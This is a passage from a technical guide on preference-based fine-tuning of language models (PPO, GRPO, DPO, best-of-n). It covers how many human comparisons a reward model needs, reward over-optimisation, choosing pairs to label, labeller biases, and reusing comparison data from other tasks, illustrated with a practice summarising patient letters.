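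### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, approaches the tilted policy by trial and error. The policy writes summaries for a batch of letters, and the reward model scores them. Training then subtracts the KL penalty, which is calculated by comparing the policy's probabilities with those of the frozen copy. A value model, usually about as large as the policy, predicts how much reward to expect at each point in the summary. The advantage is the actual reward minus the expected reward. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

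PPO also limits the size of each update by comparing a token's new probability with its probability when the policy generated it. With a limit of 0.2, for example, training gains nothing from raising a good token's probability by more than 20%. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, PPO involves four models: the policy, the frozen copy, the reward model and the value model.

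Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the group's average score takes the place of the prediction:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four summaries of a letter score 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.5, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.64. Their advantages are about 1.09, 0.62, −0.16 and −1.55. Every token in a summary gets the same advantage, so the method doesn't identify which words raised or lowered the score. If all four summaries score the same, the rewards provide nothing to learn from.

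*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, estimates that removing the value model frees close to half of a run's memory. But Lambert notes that GRPO often needs many more responses per prompt. GRPO also usually puts the KL penalty directly into the training loss, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used GRPO to save memory and computing. GRPO is best known for training on right-or-wrong rewards, but the same formula works with a reward model's scores.

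### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the tilted policy also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

A policy and its starting point therefore imply a reward for every response. The sum Z(x) is still impossible to compute, but it depends only on the letter, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Putting the implied rewards into the usual reward-model loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

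loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

At the start of training, the policy and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training triples the probability of the summary the doctor chose and halves the probability of the rejected one, then with β = 1 the implied chance of the doctor's choice is 6/7, or 0.86, and the loss falls to 0.15. Training is much like supervised fine-tuning, except that each example contains a summary to favour and one to avoid.

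DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or a value model, and the language model doesn't have to generate text during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as optimising the policy directly on preference data, so it still needs the doctors' choices. With PPO, the language model can also learn from the practice's unlabelled letters by writing new summaries of them for a reward model to score, but DPO can't use the letters this way.

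The original DPO tests are now dated, as they used models of at most 6 billion parameters. In one, GPT-2 Large had to continue film reviews positively, and an automatic classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the true reward. Since both methods aim for the same tilted policy, this suggests that PPO optimised less well in those runs, not that separate reward models are a bad idea.

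Rafailov and colleagues trained on the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon's team had collected. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, and PPO's beat them 57% of the time. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, where neither policy had been trained further. Its summaries won 36% of comparisons with the references, and PPO's won 26%.

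### Cost, access and changing your mind

| Route | Work for each new response | Access to the language model | To change the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n responses and n scores | Its text | Change n |
| RAD | One response, with reward-model calls at every token | Its top logits at each step | Change the weight w |
| PPO or GRPO | One response | Its weights, with four models in training for PPO and three for GRPO | Train again |
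| DPO | One response | Its weights, with two models in training | Train again |

Best-of-n works even if the practice rents a language model from a provider that returns only text, while RAD needs one that also returns logits and lets the practice choose each token. A developer can undo retraining by loading the old weights, but trying a different β usually requires another training run. The advantage of training is that the computation it requires doesn't grow with the number of letters.

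The most direct comparison of results comes from Deng and Raffel's 2023 experiments with GPT-2 Large, so it is also dated. In the toxicity test, the model wrote 25 short continuations of each prompt, and the toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. In the sentiment test, the model had to continue negative text positively. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger model predicted the text, and lower usually means more fluent. Quark is another method that trains the language model.

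| Method | Toxic rate | Perplexity | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.7% | 11.3 | 0% | 11.4 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 | 43.1% | 15.2 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 | 46.6% | 14.5 |
| RAD, w = 30 | 2.6% | 12.7 | 43.9% | 16.7 |
| RAD, w = 100 for toxicity, 60 for sentiment | 0.5% | 13.7 | 53.2% | 25.1 |

RAD roughly matched the training methods, and a higher weight strengthened the effect but made the text less fluent. Neither the toxicity comparison nor the sentiment comparison is quite fair. The toxicity figures for PPO and Quark came from an earlier paper that used an older version of the scoring tool. For sentiment, both were trained using the same classifier that later scored them, which should have helped them. RAD was much less effective on LLaMA 65B, where a weight of 100 cut the toxic rate only from 21.5% to 8.1%. Deng and Raffel suspect this was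 because LLaMA splits text into different tokens from the ones their reward model had learned.

For a few hundred short letters a week, best-of-n is the sensible first choice because it needs no training beyond the reward model and the practice can stop using it at any time. A busier service could combine methods. Mudgal and colleagues applied their block method to a model already trained with DPO. With 8 continuations per block, it did about as well as the model without DPO training did with 32.

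## How many human comparisons does a task need?

The practice needs a reward model before it can use best-of-n, and training one requires comparisons made by doctors. Published experiments have used from a few thousand comparisons to several hundred thousand. At one pair per letter and 300 letters a week, the practice would need about four months to collect 5,000 pairs and almost four years to collect 60,000. The number it needs depends on the task and on how strongly it then optimizes for the reward model's score.

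### Five thousand choices for a change of style

The best-known low figure comes from 2019 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, who used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two of their four tasks, the model continued a short book excerpt for about a sentence, and labellers picked the best of four continuations of each excerpt. They looked for "positive and happy" text in one task and vividly descriptive text in the other.

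The loss used only the first step of the Plackett–Luce model, which is the probability that the chosen continuation ranks first. Each four-way choice places the winner above three others, so 5,000 of these choices give more information than 5,000 pairwise comparisons but less than 15,000 separate ones.

Labellers preferred continuations from the models trained on 5,000 choices over those from the original model 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Models trained on 20,000 choices were barely better, beating the 5,000-choice models only 52% of the time on sentiment and 53% on descriptiveness. Results got worse only with fewer than 5,000 choices.

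These labels were fairly noisy. On sentiment, the hired labellers picked the same continuation as the researchers 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and about 60% agreement among the researchers themselves. These few noisy labels were enough, probably because the pretrained model could already tell happy text from sad text. Ziegler and colleagues point to earlier work in which language models learned to classify sentiment from very few examples.

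The team also trained a policy without human choices, using the score of a classifier that recognised positive Amazon reviews as the reward. Labellers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human choices to this one 77% of the time, which suggests that a classifier of product reviews is a poor judge of whether a story is happy.

The team used the same classifier to simulate a human labeller. A program chose whichever continuation the classifier scored higher, and the team trained a reward model on those choices. Because the classifier's score was the true reward, they could compare the result with reinforcement learning on that score. With a smaller, 124-million-parameter policy, training with the reward model needed between 20,000 and 60,000 simulated choices to do nearly as well.

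That is several times the 5,000 that were enough in the human test, but the two tests measure different things. The human test shows when extra labels stop making a difference that readers notice. The simulated test measures how far the results still are from those of training on the true reward, and readers may not notice the last part of that gap. So 5,000 labels were enough to make text clearly happier, though not necessarily as happy as possible.

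### Summaries needed more comparisons, and newer ones

For the other two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and news articles, Ziegler and colleagues collected 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels. They had to collect these labels online, which means that labellers kept judging new text from the policy as it changed, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times after its initial training. In offline collection, labellers judge only what the original model writes.

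Online collection brought a clear benefit for summaries but not for style. With 60,000 labels each, the online summary policy beat the offline one 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news. As training continues, an offline reward model has to score summaries that look less and less like the ones its labellers compared. The offline policy's Reddit summaries were also often inaccurate.

The effect of the extra labels is harder to judge. On Reddit posts, the 60,000-label policy beat the 15,000-label one 79% of the time but the 30,000-label one only 40% of the time. On news, it beat the 15,000-label policy only 47% of the time but the 30,000-label one 62% of the time. Results vary a good deal between training runs, and repeating runs with human labellers was expensive, so these figures can't reliably show how performance changes with the number of labels.

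The 60,000-label policies had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. They chose which sentences to copy with some skill. On Reddit, the policy's summary started with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but almost never when the post opened with "hi" or "okay". Copying also kept the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries to be accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

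Labellers preferred the copied summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policy's summaries 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news. They had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. Another 60,000 labels from the same people under the same instructions would probably have reinforced the copying.

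Online collection was also difficult. By the time the team identified a careless labeller, some of that person's choices had already gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead: label some responses, train the reward model, train the policy against it, then label a batch from the new policy. Stiennon and colleagues used a similar number of comparisons, about 65,000, in their later Reddit study, but they supervised the labellers more closely and got much better summaries.

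### More pressure needs more data

Over-optimisation limits how far a team can optimise a language model against a reward model trained on the team's comparisons. Measuring that limit takes far more human labels than anyone wants to buy, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of human labellers. It defined the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality, called the gold reward. That model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general requests, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. The researchers set aside 10,000 of these pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, whose scores were the proxy reward.

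The team then optimised against the proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and checked the gold reward along the way. The proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward's gain:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

In both formulas, a larger α means more improvement, and a larger β means the improvement wears off sooner. The values depend on the reward model's size and its data. The best-of-n formula is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

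As an example with made-up values, suppose α is 1 and the practice can have a reward model with β = 0.25, or one with β = 0.2 if it collects more comparisons. The formula then gives the following gains.

| Summaries per letter (n) | KL divergence | Gain with β = 0.25 | Gain with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
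| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

The better reward model adds about 5% to the gain with 4 summaries per letter, and a third with 1,400. A practice that only picks from a few summaries can therefore manage with a weaker reward model, and fewer comparisons, than a company that heavily optimizes a policy against the reward model's scores.

Gao and colleagues discuss several reasons why the proxy and gold rewards diverge, including noise. If the proxy is the gold reward plus random error, then picking the highest scores also favors outputs whose errors raised their scores. When the gold reward and the error have equal variance, only half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the gold reward. But the gold reward still rises with the proxy, so this kind of noise can't explain why it eventually falls.

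As with the garbled Reddit summaries, the fall probably comes from responses unlike any in the training comparisons. For example, the longer of two ordinary summaries may usually be better, and a reward model can extend that pattern to summaries too long for any doctor to want to read. Comparisons of the policy's own overlong summaries would correct this, but more comparisons of ordinary ones might not. Gao and colleagues calculated, under simplifying assumptions and without running the experiment, that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, would raise the final gold reward by β × d × ln k.

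Their results on the amount of data are less tidy than the formulas. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass this threshold, although the team had other internal results that contradicted this.

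The second result is that repeating comparisons doesn't substitute for collecting more. Training the reward model four times on the same comparisons instead of once left the gold reward unchanged, while training it once on four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially. So a lack of training steps doesn't fully explain why the small datasets did poorly.

The figure of 2,000 comes from GPT-3-era models judging all kinds of requests, and some tasks need fewer comparisons. The robot in the 2017 experiments learned its backflip from about 900. Still, a practice that plans to train a reward model from an ordinary language model on 500 comparisons should expect very little from it.

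A KL penalty didn't make up for missing data either. In these experiments it had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, though the researchers warn this could depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be assumed to suit the other.

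Newer models still over-optimise. In the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, about 21,000 pairs labelled by a gold model were available to train the judges. One policy, trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering, reached a gold rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained against the off-the-shelf version of the same judge, which had not been trained on those pairs, scored 542. The benefit of the comparisons had disappeared by then, but stopping training earlier would have preserved it.

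### A ceiling that rises slowly

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, the most KL divergence the policy is allowed, then the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

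The reasoning starts from the simplifying assumption that each possible response has a quality drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Steering a language model then amounts to picking a good draw. The tail of a bell curve thins out quickly, so finding a response t standard deviations above average takes roughly e^(t²/2) draws. Equivalently, the best of m draws is about σ√(2 ln m) above average. The best of 1,000 draws is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is only 4.9.

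Both limits follow from this. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so the expected quality of the rest is just the average, and the policy can't expect to beat the best of those 2M. The divergence budget works in a similar way. Picking the best of e^K responses costs at most K nats, and no policy with that budget can gain more than σ√(2K). Together, the two limits give

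gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here p is the share of all responses that could be answers to a new prompt. It crudely approximates how well comparisons on one letter carry over to the next.

Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable choice of pairs can come close to this ceiling. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses uses about M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The best of √(2M) draws is worth less than the best of 2M, but only by a factor of about √2 when M is large, because ln √M is half of ln M. Noisy labels lower the constant without changing the form of the law.

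Collecting more comparisons raises the ceiling slowly. If K is large enough not to matter, the ceiling grows with the square root of ln M, ignoring p and the other constants. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles ln M from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 raises it by 4%, and going from 5,000 to 60,000 raises it by 14%. The policy must also be free to move further, because K has to grow in step with ln M, so a team that buys more comparisons but keeps its old divergence limit may gain nothing.

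The idealised law underestimates how much data small amounts of steering need. Best-of-16 uses at most 1.84 nats, so under the law K becomes the tighter limit after the first handful of relevant comparisons. But no real reward model is any good after so few, because it first has to learn which features of a text go with quality. The law accounts for that learning only through the rough allowance in p.

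The experiments tested the part of the law that concerns M. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The team produced 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 chat prompts and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

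For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. So returns do diminish, at least in this set-up. The exact form of the curve is less certain, because ln M explained 99.0%, which the test couldn't distinguish from 99.2%. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted better by a small but statistically significant margin. With noisy labels, where 33.6% of the choices were reversed, the fits were somewhat looser, and ln M fitted slightly better than √(ln M) for the smallest proxy.

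The team used no human labels. Instead of training a policy, they selected among responses that one fixed model had already written, or reweighted them using the tilted-policy formula. The gold scores didn't exactly follow a bell curve. M grew only by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs each, so the results don't show whether the practice should label many pairs from a few letters or a few pairs from many. The fitted curves include a free constant, so the 41% applies to the idealised law and not to the measured gains.

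Using the peak also requires finding it. The researchers could read the gold reward at every n, but the practice would need its doctors to judge summaries at several values of n. It should therefore set aside some of its comparisons to decide when to stop.

### Choosing which pairs to label

If more comparisons help so slowly, it makes sense to ask doctors only about the most useful pairs, an approach called active learning. In their statistical survey, Liu, Shi and Sun explain what makes a pair informative under the Bradley–Terry model. For a simple reward model, the information in a comparison is proportional to the product of two factors. The first is P(1 − P), where P is the predicted chance that the first response wins, and the second grows with the difference between the two responses' features. The first factor is 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely to win, but only about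 0.02 when P = 0.98. The ideal pair is therefore two very different summaries that a doctor is predicted to be equally likely to prefer.

Researchers disagree about how close in reward two compared responses should be. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties, since those are the most ambiguous. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend moderate differences, along with variety in the responses. They also found that comparing responses to different prompts made labelling more efficient, though it would be odd to ask a doctor, for example, to compare two unrelated letters.

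In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got their best results from pairs of responses with large gaps in predicted quality. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models, predicted the quality of each with a margin of error, and had a judge model label one pair. They then used the labelled pairs to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

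| How the pair was chosen | DPO, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A 32B model's response over a 0.6B model's, with no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

DPO worked better with 5,000 to 10,000 large-gap pairs than with 60,000 random ones. Reward models gained less. They needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full set without active selection, or about a third fewer pairs. The last row is a reason for caution about the DPO result. Assuming that the larger model's response was better worked as well as any labelling, although much of its lead came from a single test. DPO may depend more on having a clearly good and a clearly bad example than on anyone's judgement of a close call. A reward model also has to rank close pairs correctly, and training one on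 the unlabelled pairs gave by far the worst results.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, claims the largest reduction in comparisons. Its reward model had 100 slightly different scoring layers. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and the method selected the pair for which the layers' predictions of the winner varied most. For a prompt asking for the sentiment of a passage about drinking water, for example, it would pair "positive" with "Neutral" rather than "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." The resulting policy, trained with fewer than 20,000 choices, matched one trained offline on 200,000.

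Choosing pairs accounts for only part of that tenfold saving. The new method also updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices between responses, while the offline baseline used only the starting model's responses. A version with the same continual updates but randomly chosen pairs already did much better than the baseline. The paper's headline figure, a thousandfold saving at a million choices, is extrapolated from these curves. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices between responses. Earlier studies of active selection reported savings of two to five times, according to Asghari and colleagues.

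*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit. The study repeatedly trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO on fresh responses, choosing the pairs either at random or by a method that looked for uncertain prompts and large gaps in implied reward. Compared with random choice, the method gave no consistent improvement in win rate, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in one weak model. When a weak judge supplied the labels, both ways of choosing pairs could produce win rates above 90% while scores on general ability tests dropped by more than 10%, so careful selection did not prevent over-optimisation.

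The different pools of responses may explain part of the conflict. Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 models of very different quality, so a random pair could easily be a poor one. Oh and colleagues chose among responses from a single policy, which are all fairly similar and relevant to what that policy needs to learn. The practice's situation is closer to the second study, since one language model writes all its summaries. Random pairs, collected in batches as the policy changes, are therefore a reasonable default, and the practice can leave out near-identical summaries without any special method.

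A team can also try to learn more from each labelled pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement between annotators as a sign of how strong a preference is, and matches ordinary Bradley–Terry training on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires more than one annotator per pair, so a team that currently buys one label per pair could have to pay for more labels in total.

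## What must the comparisons be like, and can they be borrowed from other tasks?

A few thousand comparisons can still produce a poor reward model, because their value depends on how closely the compared texts resemble the summaries that the reward model will have to score. This matters if the practice has pairs of summaries from last year's language model, or finds a large free dataset in which people compared chatbot answers.

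### Comparisons go out of date

Suppose the language model at first leaves a symptom out of half its summaries. When doctors compare pairs of these summaries, their choices mostly teach the reward model to give higher scores to summaries that mention symptoms. Once reinforcement learning has fixed the omissions, good and bad summaries differ in some other way, such as whether they say a patient's dizziness began before or after the new tablets, and the early comparisons contain little evidence about that.

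The usual remedy is on-policy data, meaning comparisons between responses from the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means data from the latest version of the policy. Labellers could not keep up with that, because the policy changes at every training step. In *Preference Data*, another chapter of the RLHF Book, Lambert explains that people who collect preferences use the term more loosely, for responses from the current family of models.

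In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a 52-billion-parameter model and pick the more helpful of two responses at each turn. The initial model was used for 44,000 of these comparisons. Another 52,000 came from best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16, using a reward model trained on the initial data. The last 22,000 came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The team collected these over about five weeks, updating the reward model and the policy roughly once a week.

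Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from the weekly updates. The team also ran a controlled experiment that held the amount of data fixed, because the crowdworkers had changed during the project and had probably improved. The fresh data helped most among high-quality responses. The reward models were least accurate when both responses had high scores, partly because the early data contained few excellent responses.

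The reward models could also go badly wrong on unfamiliar text. In one test, the question was how US presidential elections work. One answer admitted to not knowing, and the other gave a confident explanation that contained errors. The reward models strongly favoured the confident one. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be because people had written both answers, while the training data contained only models' responses.

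They also devised a check that the practice could use without buying more labels. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. Both reward models' scores showed similar progress for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used to train the policy gave it higher scores than the other did, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. The check can't reveal errors that both halves share.

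Later evidence suggests that the model a reward model is trained from, and the prompts its comparisons cover, matter too. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained one policy, the open model Tulu 3 8B, with PPO against 17 reward models. The results were much worse when the reward model had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, even though that model and Tulu 3 come from the same base model. They were also much worse when the reward model's comparisons covered different prompts from those in the PPO training.

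Lambert cites this work as evidence for on-policy data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the responses, because one change replaced the reward model's starting weights and the other replaced its whole dataset. It is still a good reason for the practice to start its reward model from the language model that writes the summaries, as Stiennon and colleagues did for Reddit posts.

### What it takes to buy comparisons

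Companies that want human comparisons usually buy them from a specialist vendor. Lambert reports that vendors are short of labellers and give priority to customers who are famous or have large budgets. Some have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard terms often forbid the buyer from publishing what it makes with the data.

The buyer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions, including what to do in awkward cases. The data then arrives in weekly batches, typically for six weeks. The early weeks are for calibration, and the buyer can expect to discard more data from them than from later weeks. By the fourth or fifth week, the comparisons should be visibly improving the model. If they aren't, the buyer may have to spend the rest of the contract collecting comparisons of responses from a model it doesn't trust.

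Lambert puts a small contract of this kind at about $500,000. Large developers repeat the cycle many times, and Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Many newer teams avoid the expense by using an existing reward model or labels from another AI model. There is little public evidence on how best to collect human preferences, because as of 2026 no open model has come with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it.

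The practice would use its own doctors, but it faces some of the same problems on a smaller scale. It should get its training code working on a few dozen pairs before asking anyone to label thousands, and expect to discard the first week's labels once the doctors have settled their disagreements.

Anthropic's process was more informal. Crowdworkers decided for themselves what "helpful" meant, and Anthropic selected them by the quality and variety of their conversations instead of checking their labels. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in the Reddit summarisation study. On the same sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, probably because some of the labellers' individual mistakes had averaged out.

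### Habits that labellers share

A habit that most labellers share doesn't average out. The Bradley–Terry loss raises the score of anything that helps predict their choices, whether or not it makes a response better. Lambert lists several common habits, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, a good opening, and agreement with the user's opinion. Anthropic's crowdworkers often chose responses with broken web links, since nobody expected them to do much fact-checking.

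This makes it hard to interpret a better fit to human choices. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four extra measurements of each response in Anthropic's data: length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' ability to separate chosen from rejected responses rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, though each measurement alone had a weak effect. The improved models predict labellers' choices better, but part of what they predict may be the labellers' habits.

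The two-sentence limit leaves little room for a bias towards length. Flattery is less of a risk here than in tasks where the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, because patients write the letters and doctors judge the summaries.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduced formatting bias in a finished reward model in three steps, without retraining the model.

1. They had a language model write 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with formatting such as headings and bold type and the other in plain text.
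2. They ran both versions through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's hidden state into many features, of which only a few are active at once. They picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting.
3. Whenever the reward model scored a response, they set those ten features to zero and rebuilt the hidden state from the rest.

The table gives average accuracy for six reward models on RM-Bench, a test that varies the formatting of correct and incorrect answers.

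| Formatting of the two answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer has more | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Both have the same | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Incorrect answer has more | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The bias shrank, but most of it remained. When the incorrect answer looked better, the corrected models were barely more accurate than chance, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The method also worked for politeness. Adding polite phrases to the wrong answers cut one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and the correction raised it to 66.0%. But a developer has to know about a bias beforehand and write pairs that differ only in the feature that causes it. Such pairs are easy to write for bold type and much harder for agreement with the user.

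### Using another task's comparisons

Comparisons from another task can be worse than having none. Anthropic collected separate data on harmlessness by asking crowdworkers to provoke the model and mark the more harmful response. Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on this data, and those trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the helpfulness data. The two standards can conflict, since the more helpful answer to someone planning a bank robbery is usually the more harmful one.

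Training on a mixture solved most of the problem, especially for larger models. Bai and colleagues also added comparisons of Reddit summaries to the mixture, and accuracy did not drop on the summaries or the dialogues. So the practice could reasonably add public data to its own comparisons, though replacing them entirely with it is riskier.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) identifies the margin, the true difference in score between two responses, as one of two things that determine how well a reward model does on a target task. If a good summary should score 2 points higher than a bad one and the model's estimate of that difference is off by 1.5, the model still ranks them correctly. If the true difference is only 0.5, the same error could reverse the order.

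The other is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the target task. Suppose that in every pair of responses in a borrowed dataset, either both name a medicine or neither does. A scoring rule that rewards naming the medicine would then fit the data as well as one that ignores it. Connectivity divides how much two rules disagree on the training comparisons by how much they disagree on the target task's responses, and takes the lowest value over all such pairs of rules. A value near zero means that the training comparisons barely distinguish some rules that disagree on the target task.

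For any threshold k above 0, the paper proves, under idealised assumptions, that with high probability

accuracy ≥ (share of target pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × C / (k² × connectivity)

D is a constant. C is larger for more flexible reward models and normally falls as the dataset grows, so better coverage and more data both reduce the same error term. Neither helps with pairs whose true margins are tiny.

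To try this on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained four simple scoring layers, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four layers on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, mostly about safety | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
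| SHP, preferences from Reddit | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback itself | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Using another dataset lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points. The Reddit data had the smallest margins but gave the highest accuracy of the three borrowed datasets, which fits the idea that coverage matters. Four datasets are too few to establish the pattern, though, and the safety data gave slightly higher accuracy than Anthropic's despite being lower on both measures, a difference small enough to be noise. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the accuracies don't directly measure agreement with people.

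In the paper's simulations, low connectivity reliably led to poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Connectivity is therefore more useful for rejecting a dataset than for choosing one. According to the paper, making pairs by editing one response into the other can also break the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model, so adding errors to good summaries to get "rejected" examples easily calls for caution.

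Training a reward model on comparisons from one task can improve it on a second task and make it worse on a third. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter generative judge on mathematics comparisons alone. Its accuracy on code rose from 86.8% to 91.6%, probably because mathematics and code both involve checking a chain of steps. Its accuracy on safety fell from 71.9% to 68.9%.

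### Specialists and generalists

When Su and colleagues added the missing code and safety comparisons to the training data, safety accuracy rose to 82.2%, but mathematics accuracy fell from 96.4% to 92.6%. They addressed this by training a separate specialist for each subject and then merging the three into one judge.

In the merging stage, the new judge writes its own critique of two responses, and the specialist for that subject computes the probability it would have given to each token. Training makes a token more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the new judge did, and less likely if it gave a lower one. This provides feedback on every token, not just on the final verdict. Mathematics critiques are long and made up 63% of the tokens, so the method gives each subject a fixed share of the influence on training. Without that correction, accuracy was 3.4 points lower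 on code and 2.5 points lower on safety.

Across twelve tests, the merged judge averaged 79.5%, compared with 79.1% for the three specialists on their own subjects. With a different starting model, the merged judge beat a jointly trained one on all four main benchmarks but trailed the specialists on each, by up to 4.7 points. Merging lets a developer run one judge instead of three, but it still requires data for all three subjects. The combined skills hardly carried over to ordinary chat, where the merged judge scored 61.0% and the untrained model 59.4%.

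General reward models have even more trouble when the standard is a matter of style. In RMGAP, the benchmark of stated preferences mentioned earlier, one request is for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another is for an explanation suited to teenagers at a community workshop. Even when choosing between two responses instead of four, the best model was right only 70% of the time.

Larger models didn't solve this. Zhou and Li found that a prompted model with 235 billion parameters was about as accurate as a scalar reward model with 8 billion. They also reworded each request without changing its meaning. The small model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the large one. So it probably isn't enough to tell a general reward model that the summaries are for a doctor sorting letters by urgency.

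### Showing a reward model a few examples

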